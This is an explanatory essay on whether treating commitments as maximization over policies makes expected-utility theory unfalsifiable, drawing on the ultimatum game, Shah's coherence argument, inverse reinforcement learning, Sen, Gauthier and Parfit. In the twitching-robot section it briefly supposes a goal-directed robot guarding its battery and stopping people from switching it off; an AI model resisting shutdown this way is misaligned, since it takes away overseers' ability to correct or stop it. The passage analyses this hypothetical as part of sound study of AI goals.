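# Does explaining commitment as higher-level maximization make expected-utility theory unfalsifiable?

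## What is expected-utility theory, and why do commitments seem to break it?

According to expected-utility theory, an agent ranks risky options by the probability-weighted average of the utilities of their outcomes. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the idea in 1738 to explain why people will pay only a modest sum for a gamble whose average winnings are infinite. It has since become the standard account of choice under uncertainty. Economists use it to explain the demand for insurance, for example, and much of game theory rests on it.

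Promises and threats are hard to explain with expected-utility theory. An agent known for carrying out threats even when doing so hurts it often gets better treatment than an agent that always takes the best available option. But when the time comes to carry out a threat, doing so is plainly not the best available option. Some defenders of the theory answer that such an agent still maximizes expected utility, but by choosing among whole rules of conduct instead of single acts. Their critics reply that this explanation would fit any behavior and so predicts nothing.

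### Lotteries, outcomes and utilities

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the calculation with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, an outcome with utility 5. If she leaves it, she either gets wet, with utility 0, or walks dry with free hands, with utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she takes it. If the utilities were instead 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry with free hands, the order of the outcomes would be the same. But leaving the umbrella would have an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she would leave it. Her choice therefore depends on the gaps between the utilities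 as well as their order. The choice of zero point and unit makes no difference, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each would leave every choice the same.

Decision theorists call an option a lottery when they describe it only by its possible outcomes and their probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home, for example, is a lottery with a 60% chance of getting soaked. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number.

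It is fair to wonder what entitles anyone to such numbers. The usual answer is a theorem that bears the names of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. It begins with an agent's preferences between lotteries and places four conditions, or axioms, on them:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
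- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: a preference between A and B survives when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third lottery.

If the agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries exactly as the agent does. In *Expected Utility Theory*, Mongin (1997) identifies independence as the crucial axiom, the one that produces the weighted-average form.

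Suppose an agent may end up with $0, $2 or $5 and prefers more money to less. Set the utility of $0 at 0 and the utility of $5 at 1. Continuity implies that there is some probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between $2 for certain and a lottery that pays $5 with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The utility of $2 is *p*, which might be 0.6 for a cautious agent and 0.3 for a bold one. Independence implies that replacing $2 in any larger lottery with the equivalent gamble on $5 and $0 doesn't change how much the agent values that lottery. Every lottery therefore reduces to an overall chance of $5. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers lotteries in which it is higher.

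### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem represents an agent's preferences without assuming what the agent wants or should want. An agent that prefers $0 to $5 can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility function that assigns $0 the higher utility. The preferences don't have to be selfish either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die.

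The agent doesn't need to have a number in mind either. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. The administrator accepts every measure that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and rejects every one that costs more than $600,000, and no available measure falls in between. An observer can describe these decisions as putting a price of $510,000 on a life, or equally well $590,000, even if the administrator has never thought of a price.

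How much this matters depends on what one takes utility to be. *Decision Theory*, by Thoma, distinguishes two interpretations. Realists take utility to be a real psychological quantity, such as strength of desire, while constructivists take it to be only a convenient way to write preferences down. For a constructivist, "she refused because refusing had the higher utility" adds little to "she preferred to refuse". A realist who says it is also making a claim about what moved her, and the theorem alone cannot support that claim.

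### A ten-dollar example

Commitment is an advantage in the ultimatum game, a standard game in economics. *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) describes a proposer who suggests how to split a sum of money and a responder who accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. In the game-theoretic solution, the proposer makes the smallest possible offer and the responder accepts it. When people play, the most frequent result is a fair share.

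In a smaller version of the game, the proposer has $10 to divide and can offer the responder either $2 or $5, keeping the rest. If offered $2, the responder gets $2 by accepting and $0 by refusing. These sums are material payoffs, meaning results we can measure independently of the agent's choices.

Accepting or refusing the current offer is an act. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in every situation it might face. With two possible offers and two possible replies to each, the responder has four possible policies. Suppose the proposer can see the responder's policy and wants as much money as possible.

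| Responder's policy | Proposer's offer | Responder gets | Proposer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept $2, accept $5 | $2 | $2 | $8 |
| Refuse $2, accept $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Accept $2, refuse $5 | $2 | $2 | $8 |
| Refuse $2, refuse $5 | either | $0 | $0 |

The responder who refuses $2 and accepts $5 (the "refuser") does best. It has a commitment disposition, which is a standing tendency to carry out a promise, threat or rule even when doing so leaves the agent worse off at that moment. The refuser has to turn down $2 only if a proposer misreads its policy or offers $2 anyway. The disposition must still be genuine, because a proposer who can see the policy can also see a bluff.

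In real life, proposers rarely see a responder's policy, but they may know something about the responder's past. Nowak and colleagues found that fairness evolves in an evolutionary model of the game if the proposer can learn something about which deals the responder has accepted before.

### Two verdicts on the refuser

Suppose the refuser is offered $2 and turns it down. Act-level maximization means choosing the best act in the present situation, and here accepting pays $2 while refusing pays nothing. Refusing therefore fails to maximize if the responder's utility rises with its own money and depends on nothing else that differs between the two acts. That assumption does not follow from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. A responder who hates being shortchanged more than it likes $2 would maximize by refusing.

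The other verdict keeps money as the measure and changes the options. Policy-level maximization means having the policy that does best over all situations. Against a proposer who sees policies, refusing $2 and accepting $5 brings in $5, and no other policy brings in more than $2. So the refuser maximizes after all. The relocation reading is the claim that committed agents do not refute expected-utility theory, because the maximizing takes place over policies or dispositions. (Its defenders differ over who does the maximizing: the agent, a designer, or a process such as natural selection.)

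This is mathematically legitimate, because the weighted average works for any list of options. The theory's founders disagreed about what belongs on the list. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries, while the statistician Leonard Savage used acts, which, as Thoma explains, he treated as functions from states of the world to outcomes. A policy that someone adopts in advance easily fits Savage's description, because if the states are the kinds of proposer one might meet, the policy fixes a payoff for each.

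The relocation reading still rules out some behavior if it is applied consistently. A responder who accepts any offer maximizes at the level of individual acts but fails to at the policy level, because accepting everything earns $2 where another policy would have earned $5. Anyone who defends the refuser by moving to the policy level must therefore count the responder who accepts everything as failing to maximize.

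The objection is that a defender of the theory doesn't have to stick to one level. When a responder accepts $2, the defender can say that it maximizes over acts, and when a responder refuses $2, that it maximizes over policies. A responder who refuses both offers might be building a reputation for a later game, or might enjoy seeing proposers get nothing. To rationalize behaviour is to find a utility function, and beliefs if necessary, under which the behaviour counts as maximizing. If the defender can choose both the level and the utility function, each of the four policies can be rationalized. (Whether every possible pattern of behaviour can be rationalized is a mathematical question, and it has a proof.) In that case, knowing that a responder maximizes expected utility doesn't help predict what it will do with $2. The theory has no empirical content, meaning that it rules out no possible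 observations.

Economists have had this dispute before over other cases, such as voting. A single vote hardly ever changes an election, so its effect on the result doesn't easily explain why anyone votes. One can add a psychic reward for doing one's civic duty, but Blume and Easley (2007) report in *Rationality* that economists often regard such explanations as "nearly tautological".

### Advice and description

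The objection applies to expected-utility theory as a description of what agents do, because a description has to rule out some behavior. Many people also read the theory as advice, and ignoring advice does not refute it. For example, a responder who accepts $2 does not refute the advice "Be the sort of responder who refuses $2, if proposers can tell," whether or not that advice is good.

Blume and Easley complain that economists slide from one reading to the other. Textbooks defend transitivity with the money pump, a series of trades in which someone with circular preferences pays to end up where they started. This gives people a reason to avoid circular preferences, but it isn't evidence that they do. Similarly, the refuser's $5 is a good reason to become a refuser, but it doesn't show that any actual responder refuses $2 because of it.

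Vagueness about the options also harms the theory's advice, but in a different way. Thoma points out that if we can distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, the axioms may no longer constrain anyone's choices much.

### False, tautological or unfalsifiable

People who say that expected-utility theory "predicts nothing" can mean several things, some of which are incompatible. If the theory is false as a description, it has empirical content, because it ruled out something that happened. The best-known evidence of this kind comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who in 1953 asked people two questions, which Mongin gives as follows. Would you rather have 100 million francs for certain, or a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing? And would you rather have an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, with nothing otherwise?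 Most people chose the certain 100 million in the first case and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

No utility function *U* over those sums of money allows both. Write the first choice as an inequality, subtract 0.89 *U*(100) from each side, and what remains is

0.11 *U*(100) > 0.10 *U*(500) + 0.01 *U*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *U*(0) from each side of the second inequality gives the same two quantities with the inequality reversed. Anyone who makes both choices therefore violates the independence axiom, at least if the outcomes consist only of money.

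A tautology, such as "the responder will either accept or refuse", is true by logic alone, whereas an unfalsifiable theory might be false, but no observation could show it. The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that the claim "all decision-makers maximize something" is unfalsifiable but not a tautology, because nobody can examine every decision-maker or check the infinitely many things that one of them might be maximizing.

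Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, showed that the argument fails as it stands. Suppose a consumer chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, with at least one of those preferences strict. No assignment of numbers fits these choices, so we can rule out the infinitely many candidates without trying each one. Mongin adds that many writers think observation has already falsified the expected-utility version of the claim.

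Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, agree that Boland's argument is faulty and that the claim is not a tautology, since an agent's choices might fit no ranking. They still think the claim is unfalsifiable, but for a different reason. An observer cannot be sure what the agent takes the options to be. Suppose a guest at parties takes an apple when the tray holds plenty of apples, but an orange when only one apple is left. These choices are inconsistent if the options are "apple" and "orange", but not if one of the options is "take the last apple and look rude". There are endlessly many such redescriptions, so no apparent violation can conclusively refute the claim.

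As Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge, that argument is one instance of a difficulty with testing any hypothesis, since no experimenter controls every condition that might matter. Other sciences deal with this by settling the auxiliary assumptions as best they can and then testing the hypothesis. Mongin's test takes a similar approach, because it treats the options as fixed before the consumer chooses.

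An observer can also test the theory in the ten-dollar game by choosing the options and the outcome before the responder answers. If the options are acts and the outcome is money, a responder who refuses $2 counts against the theory. If the options are policies and the outcome is still money, the evidence against it is a responder who accepts any offer even though the proposer can see that policy. The theory has no empirical content when the observer waits for the responder's answer before deciding whether the options are acts or policies.

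## Can any behaviour at all be described as maximizing something?

An observer can describe any behavior as maximizing expected utility if the utility function may depend on everything the agent sees and does. The proof takes a few lines. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), used it against the idea that a machine must have goals simply because it is intelligent. (People still dispute what it implies about the risks of AI.)

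### A utility function for every policy

A history is a complete record of what an agent observed and did, such as "was offered $2, refused". Suppose an observer knows the agent's whole policy, and so knows what the agent would do next after any series of events. The observer can then construct a utility function as follows:

1. Take any complete history and go through it act by act.
2. At each act, check whether it is the one the policy prescribes after everything that came before.
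3. Give the history utility 1 if every act passes, and utility 0 if any act fails.

An agent that follows the policy gets utility 1 whatever it observes, so its expected utility is 1. No policy can do better, because no history has a utility above 1. This is true however likely each observation is, so it holds in every environment and for any beliefs the agent has. Another policy does worse if there is any chance it will lead to an act the original policy doesn't prescribe.

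Shah's own version awards one unit for each prescribed act and adds up the units. This total can favour departing from the policy when an agent's acts affect how long it goes on acting. For example, if refusing ends a game and accepting leads to ten more rounds, a responder that follows a policy of refusing at the start earns one unit. A responder that accepts at the start and then follows the policy might earn ten. Scoring whole histories as 1 or 0 avoids the problem.

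In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues used much the same device to argue that some reward function would make a machine behave as its users intend. Their example function rewards the machine if and only if its history belongs to the set of acceptable histories. They added that the existence of such a function doesn't settle much in practice, because a machine-learning system might be unable to represent it or to learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

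In the ten-dollar game, the responder has four possible histories. The construction gives them these utilities, depending on which policy the observer wants to rationalize:

| History | Accept both | Refuse only $2 | Refuse only $5 | Refuse both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered $2, accepts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Offered $2, refuses | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Offered $5, accepts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Offered $5, refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

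Suppose the proposer offers $2 with probability 0.7 and $5 otherwise. With the utilities for "refuse only $2", the refuser's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1. If it accepted both offers, its expected utility would be 0.3. The refuser's expected utility is still 1 if the proposer can see the policy and adjusts the offer, because the refuser gets 1 after either offer. A responder that refuses everything, and so earns no money, also maximizes expected utility, given the utilities in its own column.

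With these utility functions, it no longer matters whether one looks at acts or policies. When the refuser is offered $2, refusing has utility 1 and accepting has utility 0, so refusing is the best act in the present situation. A defender of expected-utility theory who may choose any utility function over histories therefore doesn't need the relocation reading. The complaint that the theory fits everything is about unrestricted utility functions, and it applies equally to acts and policies.

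A responder that tosses a coin over every $2 offer is harder to describe as maximizing something. The observer can give both replies utility 1, but then always accepting would maximize utility just as well. Expected-utility theory never makes randomizing strictly better than every definite choice, because the value of a mixture is an average of the values of its parts. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that econometricians get around this by assuming that the agent knows something the observer doesn't, so that a definite choice looks random to the observer. Machine-learning researchers sometimes give the agent a bonus for being unpredictable. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that, with such a bonus, any policy that gives every act some chance is optimal for some reward function.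 In the simplest case, the reward for an act is the logarithm of the policy's probability of choosing it. This is not expected-utility theory in the strict sense, because the bonus depends on the probabilities with which the agent chooses its acts, not on their outcomes.

### The twitching robot

Shah's example of a maximizer without a goal is a robot that just twitches, perhaps a random number generator wired to some motors. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* explains, this robot does not want to twitch and isn't trying to make twitching more likely. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would have reason to guard its battery and stop people from switching it off, but this one does neither. If its motor burns out on Tuesday, the utility function that rationalizes its behavior assigns utility 1 to the history in which that happens.

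So both robots maximize expected utility, but only one would cause trouble for a person trying to switch it off. To tell which robot we are dealing with, we need to know something about its utility function beyond the fact that it has one.

Utility functions over histories also weaken the money-pump argument against circular preferences. A tourist who flies from London to Rome, then to Athens and then home has paid for three flights and is back where she started. If she cared only about which city she was in, this would look like a money pump, but she wanted the trip. AI Impacts, a research group, uses a similar example to suggest that the twitching agent might also care about whole histories, in which case any behavior could be what it wants.

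### A reward of zero

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's aims from its behaviour. It represents those aims as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or act, and assumes that the agent maximizes the total over time. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that these always include the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy then gets a total of zero and none does better than another. In the ten-dollar game, giving all four histories utility 0 makes all four policies optimal.

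One remedy is to accept only reward functions for which the observed policy is the single best one. According to a tutorial on the paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this excludes the all-zero reward function but still allows rewards arbitrarily close to zero. (In the ten-dollar game, one could divide every utility in the table by a million.) Ng and Russell therefore added their own criterion, looking for a reward function that clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives. That is a sensible way to choose one candidate, but the choice doesn't follow from the agent's behavior alone.

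More data wouldn't remove the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the reward function remains undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behavior. For agents that receive a bonus for unpredictability, *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states exactly how the reward can vary without changing behavior. We can assign any number Φ(*s*) to each state *s* and add Φ(*s*) − βΦ(*s*′) to the agent's reward whenever it acts in state *s* and arrives in state *s*′, where β is the factor by which the agent discounts the next period. Each step subtracts what the next step adds back, so over time only Φ of the starting state remains. The agent cannot change that, so its behavior stays the same. In the ten-dollar game, for example, adding 100 to the responder's utility whenever it is offered $2, whatever it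 replies, wouldn't change its replies, so they can't show whether it enjoys being offered $2.

Researchers in this field usually assume that an agent maximizes some reward function and try to find out which one. Rawat and Rust describe the same assumption in the part of economics that infers preferences from choices over time. The assumption is a reasonable starting point for their purposes, but if some reward function always fits, finding one that fits is not evidence that the agent was maximizing anything.

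### The same complaint in economics

The economist Paul Samuelson noticed this problem long before anyone applied it to robots. He wrote in 1937 that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result" from assuming that people maximize utility. He went on to develop the theory of revealed preference. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that this theory starts from choices and treats preferences only as a formal way to represent them.

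The economist Amartya Sen attacked this approach in *Rational Fools* (1977), partly because it leaves no room for commitment. Sen contrasts commitment with sympathy. Someone who gives money to a neighbor because the neighbor's distress upsets her acts from sympathy, and she feels better for having given. Commitment, in Sen's sense, means choosing an act that one believes will leave one worse off than some other available act. Someone who gives because she promised to, and expects to regret it, acts from commitment. (Sen allows that a committed act may happen to be the best one for the agent, as long as the agent would still have chosen it in some circumstances where it wasn't.)

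If "preferring" an act just means choosing it, this contrast disappears. The woman chose to keep her promise, so she preferred to, so keeping it had the higher utility. Her expected loss plays no part in the description. Sen doesn't deny that one can define utility this way, but it is a mistake to then treat utility as a measure of her welfare, because choosing something voluntarily doesn't show that it was good for her. Sen proposed replacing the single ranking with several, such as one by her own welfare and another by her moral views, together with a ranking of those rankings.

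*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* defends the single ranking. It defines a preference as a ranking of options with everything taken into account, including commitments, so committed people have preferences like everyone else. This is a fair answer to Sen, but utility in this sense no longer has any fixed connection with welfare. The account gives no reason to expect that people will keep costly promises, or that they won't.

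The philosopher Adrian Piper illustrates this in *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* with a character called Sylvester, who has concluded that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet. He then finds himself writing poems, publishing a little magazine and neglecting his patients, and this troubles him. If we explain this by saying that his priorities must have changed to put poetry first, and would give the same kind of explanation whatever he did, then he can never act against his priorities, and the claim that he maximizes utility doesn't constrain what he does.

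Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, argues that economists have confused the claim that people maximize utility with the claim that they maximize payoffs, meaning rewards with an explicit worth that the players and the researcher all know. He holds that experiments have falsified the claim about payoffs, but that no experiment could falsify the claim about utility.

Part of the evidence about payoffs comes from the ultimatum game. In studies by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in many cultures, players rarely reached the split that payoff maximizers would reach, and their play differed between cultures. Responders provide the clearest evidence, because someone who wanted as much money as possible would not refuse money in a game that won't be repeated. A proposer who offers half may still want as much money as possible and just expect the responder to turn down anything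 less.

Hodgson's best argument about utility resembles the one Dasgupta and colleagues made about the last apple on the tray. No two choices take place in exactly the same circumstances, so when someone's choices seem to form a cycle, a defender of utility maximization can always reply that one of the options changed between choices. Mongin showed that if the defender couldn't relabel options in this way, a cycle would refute the claim that the person maximizes utility.

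At least one of Hodgson's examples needs no relabeling. In it, people prefer $10 for certain to a 2% chance of $1,000, even though the gamble is worth $20 on average. Hodgson supposes that a defender would have to add a dislike of risky choices, but ordinary expected-utility theory already allows this preference. If $0 has utility 0 and $10 has utility 1, anyone for whom $1,000 has a utility below 50 will take the $10. The choice is evidence that people don't maximize expected money, which expected-utility theory has never required them to do.

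Hodgson's main conclusion still holds. We could say that a chicken crossed the road because doing so maximized its utility, but that would tell us nothing about why it crossed. There are, however, other options between payoff maximization and unrestricted utility maximization. For instance, an economist might claim that a responder's utility depends only on how much money they get and how unequal the split is. That claim allows a responder to refuse $2, but an experiment could still prove it wrong.

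### What the construction cannot do

Shah's construction starts from a policy that the observer already knows, so it can't predict an act the observer doesn't know about. Suppose the proposer may offer any whole number of dollars from $1 to $10. The responder then has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible policies, and the construction supplies a utility function for each. After the observer has seen replies to nine of the ten offers, two policies remain, one that accepts the last offer and one that refuses it. Each perfectly maximizes the utility function that the construction supplies for it.

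Utility functions can be more useful than this. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that researchers fitted to 110 million trips in Google Maps, reflecting how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. It can be used to evaluate a trip that nobody in the data took, because that trip also has features such as distance and hills. Route recommendations based on it were 16–24% better. A utility function that assigns 1 to a history because it contains the prescribed acts provides no comparable way to evaluate a new case.

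The construction also needs utility to depend on the agent's own acts. Suppose a responder refuses $2 when a person proposes the split but accepts $2 when a machine picks the same split at random. In both cases the responder chooses between $2 for itself with $8 for the other player, and nothing for either. If its utility depends only on the final sums, it can't be maximizing both times unless it is indifferent between those outcomes. A utility function over histories can fit both choices, because the histories differ in who made the offer and how the responder answered it. Many threats and promises are similar, because whether someone carries one out often depends on how the other side behaved and not just on who ends up with what.

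In the original game, however, restricting utility to final sums of money does not rule out any policy. A responder with utility 1 for $0, 0 for $2 and 2 for $5 will refuse $2 and accept $5, and similar assignments fit the other three policies. Ruling out every policy except accepting both offers requires the further assumption that more money is better.

In a later exchange with a critic, Shah accepted that expected-utility theory is not vacuous if one also specifies what the agent would choose in counterfactual situations. A policy already covers every offer the responder might get, so these choices must also include choices between histories. For example, the refuser could choose between a history in which it is offered $2 and refuses and one in which it is offered $5 and accepts. The construction gives both histories utility 1, which implies that the refuser is indifferent between them.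 If it prefers the history with the $5, the constructed utility function is wrong, although another one may fit. Enough choices between lotteries over histories could falsify the whole theory, because the agent might violate the independence axiom, as people did in Allais's experiment.

An experimenter can arrange some of these choices, for instance by letting the responder decide which of two proposers to face. Others are impossible to offer. Nobody can give the refuser "was offered $2 and freely accepted" as a prize, because that history only happens if the refuser freely accepts. Being asked to choose also becomes part of the record, so a responder that picks between two histories can't get either of them exactly as it was before anyone asked. Lotteries have the same difficulty. The independence axiom assumes that a prize stays the same when it becomes part of a lottery, but a history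 that includes a coin toss is not the history that would have happened without one. (The philosophers John Broome and James Dreier treat this as a question about when two outcomes count as different.)

Asking the agent what it would choose avoids these obstacles, but then the evidence is what the agent says rather than what it does. A computer program is easier to study in one respect, because an experimenter can restart it from a saved state and offer it different options after exactly the same past. But the experimenter still can't offer it a history in which nobody gave it those options.

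## Who is supposed to be maximizing when an agent keeps a costly commitment?

Suppose a responder in the ten-dollar game turns down $2. There are at least four ways to fill in the story so that something gets maximized:

- A company tried out all four policies on a large number of proposers and kept the one that earned the most money. The responder is the resulting program. It has a rule to refuse anything under $3 and calculates nothing.
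- The responder worked out before the game that refusing $2 and accepting $5 would earn the most. It decided to play that way and is now sticking to its decision.
- The responder has come to dislike lopsided splits so much that it would rather have nothing than $2 out of $10.
- Nobody knows why the responder refused, but an observer has written down a utility function that gives refusing the higher number.

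These stories support different claims about who or what is maximizing, but they are easy to confuse because the responder does the same thing in all of them.

| Claim | What does the choosing | Options | Quantity maximized | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | A designer, or a process such as natural selection | The available dispositions | Material payoffs | Another available disposition earned more, but this one won out |
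| Policy choice | The agent | Policies | The agent's own expected utility, by its beliefs before the game | The agent knew that another policy would do better, but didn't adopt it |
| New preference | The agent, after its preferences have changed | Acts | Utility according to the new preferences | The supposed preference makes no difference to the agent's other choices |
| Fitting | Nobody (an observer picks the utility function) | Whatever the observer lists | Whatever number fits | None, if utility may depend on the whole history |

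The construction that rationalizes every policy supports only the fitting claim. Philosophers have argued mostly about policy choice and whether it differs from selection and new preferences.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that keeping agreements is rational even for people who care only about their own aims. He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $4 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays a dollar more whatever the other does, so two players who each choose the best act get $1 each when they could have had $3.

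A constrained maximizer, in Gauthier's terminology, is disposed to cooperate with players who have the same disposition. MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, explains why this pays when players can recognize one another's dispositions. In that version, a constrained maximizer defects against anyone who would defect anyway, and also against anyone who would cooperate no matter what. With the amounts above, a player wins:

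| Player's disposition | Against one who always defects | Against one who always cooperates | Against a constrained maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | $1 | $4 | $1 |
| Always cooperate | $0 | $3 | $0 |
| Constrained maximizer | $1 | $4 | $3 |

The constrained maximizer does at least as well as the others against every opponent, and better than they do against other constrained maximizers. Gauthier concludes that it is rational to adopt this disposition. He argues that if it is, it is also rational to act on it, even though defecting would earn another dollar.

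In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, the philosopher Howard Sobel (1993) doubts that constrained maximization always benefits the agent who has that disposition, even when everyone can see everyone else's. Sobel describes a three-player version in which two constrained maximizers cooperate although the third player defects, because they get 3 each that way and would get only 2 if all three defected. The third does better by defecting than by joining them. But if either of the two became a defector, the other would stop cooperating as well, and both would do worse. Whether constrained maximization benefits an agent therefore depends on who else is playing. This is a question of fact, so a claim that selection or foresight produced the disposition could turn out to be wrong.

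The step from having the disposition to acting on it needs its own argument. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from David Hume about two farmers who would both gain by harvesting together. One farmer's crops ripen first, and that farmer will retire to Florida after the harvest, beyond the reach of any consequences for not helping in return. The neighbor will help only if the farmer sincerely promises to help later, and the farmer is a poor liar. But a farmer who always does what is best from now on knows that helping in return will take effort and bring no benefit, and so can't sincerely promise to do it. The neighbor therefore doesn't help, and both farmers do worse than if they had harvested together.

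Gauthier therefore judges a way of deliberating by all its effects on the agent's life, including the acts it makes possible. An agent should keep an assurance if keeping it leaves the agent better off than giving no assurance would have. The farmer passes the test, because helping and being helped is better than harvesting alone. Someone who foolishly promised to spend the day before an important interview on a trivial meeting fails it and may break the promise.

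Refusing a $2 offer in a game that won't be repeated fails this test, because the responder gets nothing and would have had $2 without any commitment. Gauthier had earlier defended carrying out threats that fail, but in 1994 he withdrew that defense for single threats. A policy of making threats can still pass. Suppose a responder meets ten proposers, and six offer $5 because they know it refuses $2. The responder earns $30, compared with $20 for accepting $2 from everyone, so it is rational to refuse the other four. If only three proposers had offered $5, the responder would have earned $15, and refusing would fail the test.

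### Parfit's objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit agreed that it can be rational to acquire a disposition like this, but denied that acting on it must also be rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) imagines a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. Before the robber leaves, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts achieved nothing, because the robber already knew that the man was insane. Yet if acts are rational whenever they come from a disposition that is beneficial to have, burning the manuscripts was rational as well.

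Gauthier's principle also has to specify when the disposition must benefit the agent. In another of Parfit's examples, a castaway makes himself ignore all threats so that his companion, who has a bomb, can't enslave him. In a momentary lapse, the companion threatens to blow them both up unless the castaway hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's early view, it is rational for the castaway to refuse and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to think that acquiring it had made the agent's life go better. So Parfit adds that the disposition once saved the castaway's life, and that a rescue party has just landed. Even on the revised principle, it is rational for the castaway to die rather than hand over the coconut.

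One could instead require that having the disposition benefits the agent at the moment of acting. That would spare the castaway, but it would also undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy helps people while they negotiate an agreement, but when the time comes to keep it, they may do better by becoming untrustworthy just long enough to break it.

Gauthier objects that a view like Parfit's makes rationality self-defeating, since rational agents would sometimes have to make themselves irrational to do well. But he concedes that the view isn't formally inconsistent, and Parfit doesn't think being self-defeating in this way is a fault. If a demon rewarded people for believing that nobody can act rationally without a pink bow tie, the belief would benefit them but still be false.

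I think Parfit has the better argument about the word "rational". But who is right matters less for expected-utility theory as a description, because both philosophers expect a trustworthy person to keep the promise. They may disagree about how people become trustworthy. In discussing nuclear deterrence, Gauthier claimed that people can't form an intention to retaliate if they believe retaliating would be irrational. Parfit thinks such beliefs might only make a disposition harder to acquire, so that people would need something like drugs or hypnosis. Evidence could bear on this disagreement because it is about psychology.

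### Is the disposition a mechanism or a preference?

In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) finds only two things that a constrained maximizer's disposition could consist of. One is a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes the agent cooperate whatever it wants at the time. Installing the mechanism may have been rational, but that explains the cooperation without justifying it. In MacIntosh's words, one has "rationally causally configured oneself to behave irrationally."

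The other possibility is that the agent has come to prefer cooperating with like-minded players so strongly that it gives up the extra dollar. Cooperating is then voluntary and rational, but nothing constrains the agent any more, because it most wants to cooperate.

This dilemma could make the policy-choice claim redundant. If the disposition is a mechanism, the claim reduces to the selection claim, and if it is a preference, to the new-preference claim. An agent that chose its policy freely and kept its old preferences would seem free to drop the policy too. Once its partner has cooperated, the agent does better by dropping it, and a partner who foresees this won't cooperate in the first place.

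MacIntosh (1991) prefers the version with new preferences, which *Retaliation Rationalized* applies to a nuclear power that wants only to minimize harm and can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. Given its present preferences, the nuclear power would do best to acquire a preference for retaliating if attacked. Once it had that preference, it would do best to act on it. Both steps are ordinary maximization, so MacIntosh calls Gauthier's theory "really the same theory in different words."

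Sobel objects that a preference can be useful without being rational. Suppose a woman is sure that only people who don't want wealth get it. According to Sobel, she may still rationally want wealth, because the rationality of her desire depends on whether she would keep it after thinking hard about wealth itself, leaving aside the effects of wanting it.

We can also observe a difference between a mechanism and a new preference. MacIntosh points out that someone bound by a mechanism should want to be free of it once it has won the other player's cooperation, whereas someone with a new preference has no reason to want to lose that preference. Suppose we could offer the refuser a free release from its disposition after the $2 offer has arrived. If it eagerly accepts, it probably doesn't prefer nothing to $2.

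### The reply from intention

Joe Mintoff argues that the dilemma leaves out intentions. His reply to MacIntosh, *Is Rational and Voluntary Constraint Possible?* (2000), gives an account of rational intention on which an agent can be constrained and still act rationally and voluntarily.

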